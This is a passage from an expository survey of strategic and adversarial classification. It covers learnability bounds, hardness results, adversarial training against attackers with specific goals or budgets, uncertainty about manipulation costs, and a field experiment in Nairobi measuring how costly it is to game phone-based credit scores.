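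Stability is easier to check than optimality. A defender can test whether a model is stable by deploying it once and retraining. To show that it is optimal, the defender has to know how every other model would perform on the data that it would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two broad approaches. One is to deploy a range of models and use the limit on sensitivity to rule out others without trying them. The other is to estimate the map from a few deployments and then minimise the estimated performative risk. This needs the gradient

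∇PR(θ) = (change in loss with the data held fixed) + (change in loss because the data move).

Retraining in small steps uses only the first term. Estimating the second requires data from several different models and an assumption about the form of the response, such as that the data shift in proportion to θ. So the defender still has to model the agents' behaviour, at least in aggregate.

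## Is an attacker with limited aims easier to learn against?

A defender who has modelled the agents correctly still has to learn a good classifier from a limited sample. People who only want acceptance seem easier to learn against than an attacker who wants any error, because they do fewer different things. Researchers have examined this intuition by studying how many labelled cases a learner needs and how much computation it takes to fit a classifier. The answers depend less on what agents want than on whether they all want it equally and find it equally hard to get.

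### Counting the possible outcomes

VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how much data it takes to learn a classifier from a given family. A family shatters a set of points if its classifiers can divide them into accepted and rejected points in every possible way. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Cut-offs on a test score have dimension 1, because no cut-off accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Linear classifiers with d features have dimension d + 1, so straight lines in a plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four.

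If the VC dimension is V, a sample of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

cases is enough to come within ε of the best classifier in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ. If V is infinite, no sample size is enough for every population.

When agents respond to a classifier, the relevant divisions are the ones that remain after every agent has moved. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, introduced the adversarial VC dimension, which counts the combinations of right and wrong decisions that a family can produce when an attacker moves every case to the most harmful point within reach. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension for their model, where each agent has a preference r for acceptance. It counts the combinations of acceptances and rejections after every agent's best response, and the sample-size formula above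 holds with this dimension in place of V. The preference r is 0 for everyone in ordinary classification, 1 for everyone in strategic classification, and 1 or −1 in adversarial classification, where agents want the opposite of their true label. With general preferences, r may take any value.

The learner sees r for every training case, along with the features and the label. This is a strong assumption about real data, since few applicants report how much they want a loan.

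When r can be 1 or −1, the strategic dimension equals the adversarial one. This is because the strategic count does not depend on true labels. For any set of agents, one can therefore assume that those who want acceptance are unqualified and those who want rejection are qualified. They then behave exactly like attackers who want any error, and each combination of acceptances and rejections corresponds to one combination of right and wrong decisions.

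A limited aim can't raise the dimension by itself, because the adversarial count already includes every set of agents who all want acceptance equally. The strategic dimension for r = 1 is therefore at most the adversarial dimension for the same reach. Allowing more values of r can raise the strategic dimension but can't lower it.

### When some people want it more

Sundaram and colleagues prove with an example that this increase can be arbitrarily large. With three agents, numbered 1 to 3, the example has eight points, one for each subset of the agents. Each classifier accepts only one of the eight points. Agent i's cost of moving is i to a point whose subset includes i, and i + 1 to any other point.

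Suppose first that acceptance is worth 2 to everyone and that agents move even if they would only break even. Agent 1 always gets in, because even the wrong list costs it only 2, and agent 3 never does, because even the right list costs it 3. The choice of list affects only agent 2, so the dimension is 1. The same happens at any other common value.

Now suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to agent 1, 2 to agent 2 and 3 to agent 3. Each agent then finds it worthwhile to move to exactly the lists that include it. Whichever list the classifier accepts, the agents on it are accepted and the others are rejected, so all eight outcomes are possible and the dimension is 3. With n agents the dimension is n, although the ordinary dimension is still 1. No agent in this example wants an error for its own sake, and the shattered agents all want acceptance, differing only in how much they value it.

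Separable costs prevent this. Under such a cost, an agent can reach every point z for which c₂(z) is at most c₁(x) + |r|, so this sum ranks all agents by their reach. If two agents want acceptance and the one with the shorter reach is accepted, the other is too. A shattered set can therefore contain at most one agent who wants acceptance and, by the same reasoning, at most one who wants rejection. The dimension is at most 2 for any family of classifiers, and at most 1 when everyone wants acceptance, which is why Algorithm 1 only has to search for a single threshold. The result excludes agents with r = 0 because they never move, and including them would restore the full complexity of the original family.

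If costs are separable, however, then between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction must be free. For example, if one student has 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature and another has the reverse, one of them must be able to present the other's marks at no cost. Sundaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic and turn to costs based on distance.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose that a move costs its straight-line distance, at the same rate for everyone. Scale the classifier so that its weights w have length 1. After responding, an agent gets in exactly when

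w·x + b ≥ −r.

The preference r acts as a known bonus added to the agent's score. The learner still adjusts only the d weights and b, and the strategic dimension is d + 1, the same as without manipulation. Cullina and colleagues proved this for adversarial agents, and the newer result extends it to any bounded set of preferences. For linear classifiers, a learner therefore needs about as much data against one type of opponent as against another when all agents share the same cost function.

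If the cost function differs from agent to agent, the dimension can be infinite even with two features and r = 1 for everyone. Suppose n agents are at the centre of a circle with 2ⁿ marked points on it, one for each possible group of agents. Let each agent's reach be a polygon whose corners are the marked points of the groups that include that agent, plus the mirror images of those points through the centre. Now consider a line that cuts off a single marked point, with only the far side accepted. Members of that point's group can reach the far side, because the point is a corner of their polygons, and no other agent can. So for every group, some line accepts exactly its members, however large n is.

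The polygons in this proof are very irregular, and real differences in price may be much simpler. In the college example, some applicants pay half price for every point, which makes the region they can reach larger without changing its shape.

### Why fitting a line can be harder against milder opponents

Sundaram and colleagues also ask how long it takes to find a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on the training cases after agents respond, if one exists. They find that this is easy when agents are adversarial and NP-hard when preferences are general. If no such classifier exists, finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even when agents don't respond.

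A drawing helps to explain why, with each agent as a dot and a disc around it showing how far the agent is willing to move. If unqualified agents want acceptance and qualified agents want rejection, a line makes no mistakes only if every unqualified disc lies entirely on the rejecting side and every qualified disc lies entirely on the accepting side. If one rubber band is stretched around all the unqualified discs and another around all the qualified ones, any line that passes between the two bands will work. Standard methods can find such a line quickly.

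Now suppose that everyone wants acceptance, but some qualified agents want it more. An unqualified agent with a disc of radius 1 and a qualified agent with a disc of radius 2 stand on the same spot. The line must miss the small disc and reach the large one, so it has to pass between 1 and 2 units from the spot. It can pass north or south of the spot, but a line halfway between those two would run through the spot and let both agents in. Fast methods rely on anything halfway between two solutions also being a solution, which is false here.

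These either-or choices multiply as the number of features grows. In the proof, agents placed along each of the d feature axes restrict every weight to between −1/√d and 1/√d. Since the weight vector must have length 1, each weight must equal one of these two extremes, which leaves 2ᵈ combinations, or about a quadrillion with 50 features. Three more agents rule out every combination except those that split a given list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

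The difficulty in this construction comes from qualified agents who want acceptance more than some unqualified ones do, not from mixed aims, since all the agents want acceptance. Fitting stays fast if every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified agent, provided everyone has the same cost function. This condition covers adversarial agents and the model of Hardt and colleagues, in which all agents want acceptance equally.

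An agent who values acceptance four times as much as others behaves like one whose costs are a quarter of theirs. The same difficulty therefore arises when all agents value acceptance equally but have different costs.

| Cost function | What agents want | Strategic dimension | Fitting a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | The opposite of their label | d + 1 | Fast |
| Same for all | Acceptance, all equally | d + 1 | Fast |
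| Same for all | General preferences | d + 1 | NP-hard |
| Varies by agent | The opposite of their label | Can be infinite | Fast |
| Varies by agent | Acceptance, all equally | Can be infinite | NP-hard |

The hardness results concern worst-case data and one way of learning, looking for a line that makes no mistakes on the training cases. Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another efficient method could learn a good classifier.

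### A simple family that becomes unlearnable

A simple family of classifiers can become impossible to learn even if all agents want acceptance equally and have the same reach. Filmus, Moran and colleagues prove this for a family with VC dimension 1 on a line in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026).

The simplified version of the construction uses agents who start at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and who can each move by up to ⅓. Each group of agents has its own classifier, which accepts one point near each member. The decimal digits of these points encode the group, with a 1 in the first place if agent 1 belongs, a 1 in the second if agent 2 belongs, and so on. For the group {1, 3}, the classifier accepts only 1.101 and 3.101. For {1, 2}, it accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. No two classifiers accept the same point, so one accepted point is enough to identify the classifier, and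 the ordinary dimension is 1. But only agents in the group can reach an accepted point, so once agents respond, the classifiers can produce every possible combination of accepted and rejected agents. The dimension after they respond is therefore n for n agents, and the full construction makes it infinite for every reach above zero.

This family encodes unlimited information in the digits of a number, which a practical classifier is unlikely to do. Filmus and colleagues turn that observation into a condition that restores learnability. A fixed formula must describe the classifiers and another must describe each agent's reach, using only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and the logical terms "there is" and "for all". An agent gets in if there is a point within reach that the classifier accepts, so the outcome after the response has a formula of the same type. A theorem from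 mathematical logic then limits how many different outcomes such formulas can produce. If the classifiers have k adjustable numbers and some classifier makes no mistakes, a sample of the order of

(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K) / ε

is enough, where K depends on the two formulas but not on ε or δ.

The condition covers linear and polynomial classifiers, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, as well as most standard measures of distance. Costs may also vary from person to person if one formula gives everybody's reach. In one example, a feature records an agent's resources and sets how far the agent can move, and linear classifiers remain learnable. The irregular polygons of the earlier proof have no such formula, because their number of corners keeps growing. The general theorem gives no value for K, so a defender can't use it to work out how many cases to collect,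 but there are explicit bounds for formulas without exponentials or logarithms.

Limiting the number of moves available to agents also makes learning easier. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) show in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that if each agent has at most k possible moves, a family of classifiers with VC dimension V has a dimension of at most about V log(kV) after agents respond. Some families reach V log k, so extra moves can increase the data a learner needs, but only slowly.

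Attackers' responses can also simplify a problem. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that these responses can reduce the dimension from infinity to 0. For example, if every classifier in a family accepts some point within everyone's reach, everyone is accepted whichever classifier the defender chooses, so there is nothing left to learn.

### Learning from one agent at a time

The results so far assume a sample of honest cases. A lender or a spam filter may instead have to learn from agents who arrive one by one and respond to the current classifier. In this online version of the problem, the learner publishes a classifier, an agent moves, and the learner sees the agent's new features and true label. The learner knows which moves are possible from each point, and an opponent may choose the order of agents. The learner tries to make few mistakes in total.

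Without manipulation, the learner can do well by following the majority vote of its candidate classifiers and, after each mistake, discarding those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining classifiers, so if one of 1,000 classifiers is perfect, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) show in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that this method can fail in every round when agents respond. Suppose a qualified applicant can move to any of ten points, and each of ten classifiers accepts a different one. Nine of the ten classifiers reject each point, so the majority vote rejects her wherever she moves. The learner has made a mistake, but it can't discard any classifier because each one alone would have accepted her. It will therefore make the same mistake on the next applicant like her.

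The remedy is to require far less than a majority to accept a point. If agents have at most k moves, the learner should accept any point that at least one in k + 2 of the remaining classifiers accept. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share of the remaining classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers and ten moves, the learner makes at most 79 mistakes instead of nine. Ahmadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on mistakes of the order of k times the logarithm of the number of classifiers. They also prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than k − 1 mistakes.

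For infinite families, the Littlestone dimension L replaces the logarithm. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) explains that L is exactly the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee when nobody manipulates. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of mistakes manipulation adds depends on when the learner sees the honest features. A learner who sees them before choosing a classifier makes on the order of L log k mistakes, while one who sees only the features after the move makes Lk, up to a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 possible moves, L is multiplied by about ten in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

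Randomness helps the learner for a limited number of rounds. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) describes a learner who occasionally accepts everyone. Agents then have no reason to change their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can discard every classifier that would have made a mistake. In other rounds the learner picks one of the remaining classifiers at random. This choice is probably right if few of them would misjudge the current agent. If many would, accepting everyone lets the learner discard many at once. A version of this method for infinite families makes on the order of √(T·L·log k) mistakes over T rounds.

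Their lower bound shows that the advantage doesn't last. In a simple version of the argument, there are n points and n classifiers, each of which accepts one point. The same unqualified agent keeps returning and can reach every point except the one that the right classifier accepts. A learner that picks any other classifier accepts her and rules out only that classifier. Hutton and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this game to prove that every learner must sometimes make at least about √(TL) or Lk mistakes, whichever is smaller. If L = 1 and there are 100 possible moves, randomness stops helping after about 10,000 agents, ignoring constants and logarithms.

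When no classifier is perfect, the natural measure is regret against the best classifier in the family, taking into account how agents would have responded to that classifier. Hutton and colleagues achieve regret of the order of √(T log N) over T rounds with N classifiers, the same rate as without manipulation. Their result requires the learner to be able to accept everyone occasionally, even if no classifier in the family does so, which a bank might find expensive. The agents must also see which classifier the learner has drawn before they move. Ahmadi and colleagues show that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if agents respond only to the probabilities with which the learner draws each classifier.

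### Easier to learn and better once learned

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every family with a finite VC dimension remains learnable against an attacker who wants any error, whatever the attacker's reach. The learner may have to output a classifier from outside the family, and may need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension. The theorem covers the family with the coded decimals, even though no learner can learn that family when agents merely want acceptance. The family's adversarial dimension is also infinite, but a finite adversarial dimension is sufficient but not necessary for learning against an attacker who wants any error.

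This is because "learnable" means that the learner can come close to the best classifier available, which may itself be poor. In the earlier example, with agents at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on, no classifier in the family accepts any of these starting points. If the agents want acceptance, the classifier for the right group is perfect, but the learner can't find it because it can't infer anything about some agents from data on the others. If the agents want the classifier to make any error, the qualified ones stay where they are, and no classifier in the family beats rejecting everyone, which a learner can do without any data.

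With the same reach, the lowest achievable error is never higher against agents who all want one outcome than against an attacker who wants any error. In the college example, it is zero instead of about a fifth. However, a learner may not be able to reach that error in practice. For linear classifiers, the sample size and computation stay manageable if all agents have the same gain and cost function and some line classifies everyone correctly after they respond. If only the gains differ, the sample size stays manageable, but the computation can become NP-hard. If the cost functions differ, knowing that all agents want acceptance doesn't guarantee that either the sample size or the computation is manageable.

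## What does a right guess about the attacker gain, and a wrong one lose?

A learner can use knowledge of what agents want and what each change costs them, but a defender usually has to guess both. Misspecification is a mismatch between the goals, costs or behaviour a model assumes and the real ones. To measure how much a right guess helps and a wrong one hurts, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained image classifiers for one kind of attacker and tested them against others. All the attackers had the usual budget of 8/255 and differed only in their goals.

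### A set of possible goals

The table u has a row and a column for each class, and its entry u(y, y′) is the value to the attacker of passing off class y as class y′. An attacker who sabotages road signs might assign 1 to passing off a stop sign as a yield sign, and 0 to errors that would cause no trouble. Correct classifications have the value 0.

A defender seldom knows the exact table, so they choose a set U of tables that seem plausible and solve

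min over f of max over u in U of E[ ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u)) ],

where δ_u is the change that an attacker with table u would make within the budget. If U contains every possible table, the worst attacker wants any error, which gives adversarial training. If U contains only the table of zeros, the attacker has no reason to change anything, which gives ordinary training. Adding tables to U protects against more attackers, but it can only raise the lowest error that a classifier can achieve against the worst of them.

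The new method follows the steps of adversarial training but uses a different attack. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a dog to pass for a truck or a ship. Adversarial training would change the picture to make "dog" less probable. The new method instead looks for the change that makes either "truck" or "ship" as probable as possible. It then trains the network to label the altered picture "dog".

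U can be very large. If an attacker wants exactly one wrong label for each class, CIFAR-10 allows 9¹⁰ tables, or about 3.5 billion. But the defender can find the worst target for each class separately, so there are only nine candidates to check per class. In some sets, one table includes every goal in the others, so training against that table covers the whole set.

Ehrenberg and colleagues used two sets of this kind with CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A within-category attacker wants only errors such as classifying a dog as a cat, perhaps because people are less likely to notice them, while an across-category attacker wants only errors such as classifying a dog as a truck.

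### When the guess about the goal is right

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. In each attack column, an attacker tries to alter every image.

| Training | Unaltered images | Within-category attacks | Across-category attacks | Attacks seeking any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
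| For within-category attacks | 78.9% | 52.5% | – | 40.7% |
| For across-category attacks | 85.1% | – | 73.4% | 33.4% |

A defender who correctly expects across-category attacks gains 6.0 percentage points on attacked images and 5.3 on unaltered ones. One who correctly expects within-category attacks gains only 2.9 points on attacked images and loses 0.9 on unaltered ones.

The difference arises because a dog is easier to pass off as a cat than as a truck. An attacker who wants any error therefore mostly causes errors within a category, such as animals, and an attacker who wants only those errors is almost as dangerous. The defender gains little from knowing that nobody wants dogs to pass for trucks, since those errors were already hard to cause, but gains more from knowing that nobody wants dogs to pass for cats, because it can then stop protecting the most vulnerable boundary.

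The pattern was the same for attackers who wanted one particular error per class. When the defender knew which errors they wanted, accuracy averaged 76.6% under attack and was 90.6% on unaltered images, compared with 68.6% and 79.8% for adversarial training. Accuracy was lower when more of the wanted errors were between classes in the same category (correlation −0.84).

A correct guess also has to rule out enough errors to be useful. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of five classes each, so an across-category attacker would accept any of 95 of the 99 possible wrong labels for each image. Training for this attacker raised ResNet18's accuracy under attack only from 25.6% to 26.2%, and slightly lowered that of another network, VGG. A within-category attacker would accept only four wrong labels per image, and training for that attacker raised ResNet18's accuracy from 40.1% to 43.5%.

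Ehrenberg and colleagues also used a German road sign dataset with 43 classes. They divided the signs into round ones, which mostly forbid or require something, and triangular ones, which mostly warn. For ResNet18, training for the right goal raised accuracy from 55.4% to 64.9% under within-category attacks and from 73.0% to 79.1% under across-category attacks.

The within-category gain depends heavily on how many images the network learns from at a time. The new method worked best with 32, and adversarial training worked best with 64. With 64 for both, the new method's gain under within-category attacks shrank from 9.5 points to 1.6, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.3 points lower than with adversarial training. The across-category gain hardly changed. In two other networks, across-category training gained 8.0 and 9.4 points, while within-category training gained 11.1 and 0.3.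 The benefit of knowing that an attacker wants across-category errors is therefore better established than the benefit of knowing that an attacker wants within-category ones.

### When the guess about the goal is wrong

If the CIFAR-10 defender trains for across-category attacks but faces an attacker who wants any error, accuracy under attack is 33.4% instead of 45.5%. This loss of 12.1 points is twice the gain from a right guess. If accuracy on attacked images is all that matters, the defender should make this guess only when it is at least two-thirds likely to be right.

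Suppose the guess is wrong and any error satisfies every attacker. The network trained for across-category attacks still makes fewer mistakes overall than the adversarially trained one if attackers supply less than about 30% of the images and the rest are unaltered. Below about 19%, ordinary training makes the fewest mistakes. If the guess is right and attackers want across-category errors, ordinary training is best only below about 10%. These thresholds apply when every error counts equally.

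An attacker who knows the defender's assumption can aim for the errors that the defender ignored. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with VGG on CIFAR-10. A network trained against across-category attacks was 23.8% accurate under within-category attacks, about half the 46.4% that adversarial training achieved. A network trained against within-category attacks was 48.5% accurate under across-category attacks, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. An ordinary network scored close to zero in both tests, so defending against some errors gave partial protection against others.

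The defender can also correctly identify the errors the attacker wants but misjudge which ones it prefers. In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted two errors per class and tried the more valuable one first. Training that treated both errors alike beat adversarial training by 64.8% to 60.8% when the attacker preferred the easier error, but lost by 54.7% to 59.6% when the attacker preferred the harder one.

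Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to limit such losses by training against an attacker who has the assumed table with probability 1 − ε and a table drawn at random from U with probability ε. In tests where the attacker wanted one specific error per class, a defender who guessed right still did better than with adversarial training at ε = 0.8. When the guess was wrong, raising ε reduced the damage. But against the worst possible table, even ε = 1 gave less protection than adversarial training, because preparing for an average attacker leaves the defender exposed to the most harmful one.

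Hedging worked better when the defender at least knew what kind of goal the attacker had. In one test, the defender prepared for the table that was easiest to defend against, but the real attacker wanted different across-category errors. The defender's disadvantage relative to adversarial training shrank quickly as ε increased, and became a small advantage at about ε = 0.7.

A defender can infer an attacker's goals from past attacks. Every attack fools an ordinary network, so Ehrenberg and colleagues could tell exactly what the simulated attacker wanted from the network's wrong answers. An adversarially trained network blocks many attacks, and when the attacker wanted one error per class, the wrong answers identified the target in only 54.2% of attacks. This was still enough to recover 90% of the errors the attacker wanted. Comparing the changes to each image with simulated attacks identified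 every target, but a real defender would rarely have the original image needed to find those changes.

### Attackers with a budget or a profit to make

With tabular data, the defender also has to guess how much each attack is worth to the attacker. Kireev and colleagues compared attackers with a fixed budget for each attack to attackers who would spend up to what they stood to gain. The researchers based some prices on underground markets and estimated others.

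| Data | Cases | Examples of prices | Gain from a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts, human or bot | 3,400 | Likes or retweets per tweet $0.025 | Number of followers |
| Card payments, honest or fraudulent | 600,000 | Device type $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | Amount of the payment |
| Home loans, repaid or not | 300,000 | Phone number $10, car ownership $100, education record $1,000 | Amount of the loan |

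Some prices rise steeply. A loan applicant can improve a credit score by paying to share the credit of someone with a perfect record. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so raising a score from x to x′ costs

$10,000 · log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ).

Going from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore costs as much as going from 0.5 to 0.75.

The simulated attacker changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. The next table shows the share of correctly classified cases that this attacker could turn into errors, averaged over three types of undefended model.

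| Limit on spending | Twitter accounts | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget | 80.2% ($1,000) | 45.3% ($10) |
| Higher fixed budget | 85.4% ($10,000) | 56.6% ($30) |
| No more than the gain | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| None | 87.0% | 68.2% |

For $1,000, an attacker could get four in five Twitter accounts misclassified, but only about one in five attacks would pay for itself, assuming each follower is worth a dollar. Card fraud was more attractive because nearly every attack against one neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125.

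The simplest defence is to ignore every feature that attackers can change. This lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, so Kireev and colleagues saw no need for a more complex defence there. Ignoring these features lowered accuracy more on the other two datasets, from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where guessing scores about 50%. On these two datasets, they tested adversarial training with either a fixed budget for every case or one based on the attacker's gain.

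Fixed-budget training worked when the defender assumed the right budget. Attackers could make substantial profits only by spending more than the defender expected. A defender who prepared for $10 and met an attacker with $1,000 lost heavily. Overestimating the budget also hurt the defender. Preparing for $30 attacks on card payments reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the features attackers could change was a better choice.

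For home loans, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against attackers who seek profit, and training for a budget of $4,000 increased their profits. An attacker can spend far more than $4,000 to get a loan of several hundred thousand dollars and still profit.

Training with a budget based on the attacker's gain, and with the minimum profit τ set at $1 million, reduced the success of attacks on home loans by 40% without lowering accuracy. This setting trains only against attacks on loans above $1 million, which is probably why decisions on other loans did not suffer. When attackers could increase the payment itself at a cost of a dollar per extra dollar, every defended model still did better than an undefended one, but stricter gain-based training no longer reliably gave more protection.

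Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that withstands attacks at a low cost also withstands them at a higher cost. This is true of their training method because it treats every error as something the attacker wants, but it is false when everyone wants to be accepted.

### How a small error in the price can hurt

Suppose the college does not know what an extra point costs, so it cautiously assumes 0.5 and sets its cut-off at 80. If a point really costs 1, the college makes ten errors, as many as it would with a cut-off of 60, which ignores gaming. A raised cut-off works only if qualified applicants can afford to reach it, so overestimating what applicants can afford also causes errors.

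In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld study a defender who must choose one linear classifier and cannot adjust it after seeing how people respond. Costs depend on a distance that weights each feature. If the defender knows the cost function and everyone shares it, moving the boundary back prevents any extra errors from gaming, so in this model the extra errors come entirely from not knowing the costs.

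Those errors can be severe. For any two cost functions with different weights and any ε up to one half, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld construct a population with these properties:

- For each cost function, some classifier makes no errors.
- Every classifier that is perfect under the first cost function errs on a share ε of cases under the second.
- Every classifier that is perfect under the second errs on a share 1 − ε under the first.

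In a version of the college example, every honest score is either 59 or 60, and only the tenth of applicants at 60 are qualified. If a point costs 1, a cut-off of 70 sorts everyone correctly. If a point costs 0.9, applicants can add up to eleven points, so everyone at 59 also gets in and 90% of decisions are wrong. If it costs 1.1, they can add only nine, so everyone at 60 is rejected and 10% of decisions are wrong. On a finer scale of scores, a smaller error in the estimated cost could cause just as many wrong decisions.

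Few real populations sit so close to the boundary. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also consider two groups of equal size, one qualified and one unqualified, whose features follow bell curves. Let m be the distance from each group's average to the midpoint between them, s the standard deviation within each group, and e the defender's error about how far agents can move. The share of wrong decisions is then

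1 − ½[ Φ((m − e)/s) + Φ((m + e)/s) ],

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The table gives the result for m = 2s.

| Error about how far agents can move | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| 0.5s | 3.7% |
| 1s | 8.0% |
| 2s | 25.0% |
| 3s | 42.1% |

Small errors about distance do little harm here. But a small error about the cost per unit of distance can cause a large error about distance, because the farthest an agent can move without a net loss is the gain divided by that cost. If acceptance is worth 10, mistaking a unit cost of 1.01 for 1.02 changes the distance by about 0.1, while mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 changes it by 500. A defender therefore needs the most precise cost estimates for the features that cost the least to change.

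### Preparing for a range of prices

A defender can choose a set C of plausible cost functions, rather than assume a single one, and look for the classifier with the lowest error under the worst of them. If the college knows only that a point costs between 0.5 and 1, this minimax rule gives a cut-off of 75. At most five of the 101 possible scores then lead to a wrong decision for any cost in that range, compared with up to ten for a cut-off of 70 or 80.

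The minimax rule is sometimes no better than rejecting everyone. In the population with scores of only 59 and 60, suppose a point could cost either 0.9 or 1.1. The minimax rule lowers the worst-case error rate from 90% to 10%, but rejecting everyone also gives 10%.

Searching through every combination of prices would be slow if there were many features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld avoid this by extending the strategic hinge loss to weighted distances. For a given linear classifier, costs affect this loss only through the most that an agent can afford to raise their score. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

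1. Find the smallest and largest possible rise in score under the cost functions in C.
2. Find the rise within this range that gives the highest average loss. The loss follows a line made of straight pieces, so only the corners and the two ends need checking.
3. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the loss at that point.

Adding a penalty proportional to the possible rise in score makes the problem convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. After T rounds with n training cases, the worst-case loss is within order 1/√T + 1/√n of the lowest achievable.

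The guarantee covers every cost function in C but none outside it, so it still holds if the cost function changes after deployment, as long as the new one is also in C. It bounds the error rate by the best achievable hinge loss, which may be much higher than the lowest possible error rate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove these results but don't test the algorithm on data, and Geary and colleagues note that research on unknown costs has considered only linear classifiers.

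A classifier can change later prices. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* models a college that sets admission rules two years in a row. The weights it gives to test scores and activities in the first year determine the range of possible prices in the second. The simulation compares a college that anticipates this effect with one that ignores it, using applicants generated from real admissions statistics.

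| Per 100 applicants | Anticipates the effect | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Applicants who manipulate, first year | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Applicants who manipulate, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The college that anticipates the effect accepts slightly more errors in the first year to make manipulation more expensive in the second. Some of the burden falls on qualified applicants, of whom 23.5 per 100 manipulate their features in the first year, compared with 9.1 at the other college. The simulation set second-year prices using the same relationship that the anticipating college assumed, so that college's advantage is the gain from a correct guess. A college that misjudged how its rules affect prices could do worse.

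## Can the cost of manipulation be measured?

Researchers can estimate what a change costs, instead of guessing, by paying people to make it and seeing how far they go. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They used the measured costs to design decision rules and tested the rules on real people, whereas the experiments described so far computed agents' responses from a formula.

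The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app scores applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan around that time. Borrowers try to game the scores, and one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months before taking $30,000 in a single day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid small cash rewards instead.

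### A model with small adjustments

The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and time spent in other apps. Each week it paid participants by a linear rule,

payment = α + β·x,

where x lists what the participant did and β gives the amount that each action adds or subtracts. Let x̄ be what the participant would do without any reward. Behaving differently costs

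½ (x − x̄)ᵀ C (x − x̄).

The diagonal of the matrix C holds the cost of changing each behaviour on its own. The other entries show whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. The best response is

x = x̄ + C⁻¹β.

This is easy to check with a single behaviour. Making n extra calls costs ½cn², so each further call costs about cn. A participant adds calls until that cost reaches the reward per call, β, which happens at n = β/c. Doubling the reward therefore doubles the number of extra calls. Everyone changes their behaviour a little, as in the credit-scoring simulation.

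Let y be the payment that a person should get, given a characteristic such as income that the rule is trying to detect. A standard rule predicts y from unrewarded behaviour. The strategy-robust rule minimises

E[ (y − α − β·(x̄ + Cᵢ⁻¹β))² ],

where Cᵢ is the cost matrix of person i. The weights β appear twice because they determine both the payment and the behaviour.

Differences in people's manipulation costs make the predictions less accurate, as differences in gaming ability did in Frankel and Kartik's scholarship example. The remedy is again usually to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. But if the people who deserve higher payments also find gaming easier, their gaming is informative, and putting more weight on those behaviours can be better. In a simulation of that case, the strategy-robust rule cut the average squared error from 20.5 to 10.4.

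### Random rewards

In the first week and some later ones, participants earned a flat payment whatever they did. These weeks showed their natural behaviour x̄. In other weeks the app offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. The amount was also random, and was occasionally a deduction. The weekly limit was 250 shillings until late October 2019, when the researchers raised it to 1,000.

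Busy people make more calls for reasons unrelated to rewards. If offers are assigned at random, busy and quiet people are equally likely to get one, so a difference in average calls must come from the reward. If an offer of 2 cents a call adds four calls on average, c is 2/4, or 0.5. Björkegren and colleagues estimated costs this way for more than 60 behaviours, and assumed that a person who is better at gaming finds all of them easier by the same proportion.

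The table gives some of the results. The last column applies the formula ½cn² to an increase of ten units in a week.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Cost of ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
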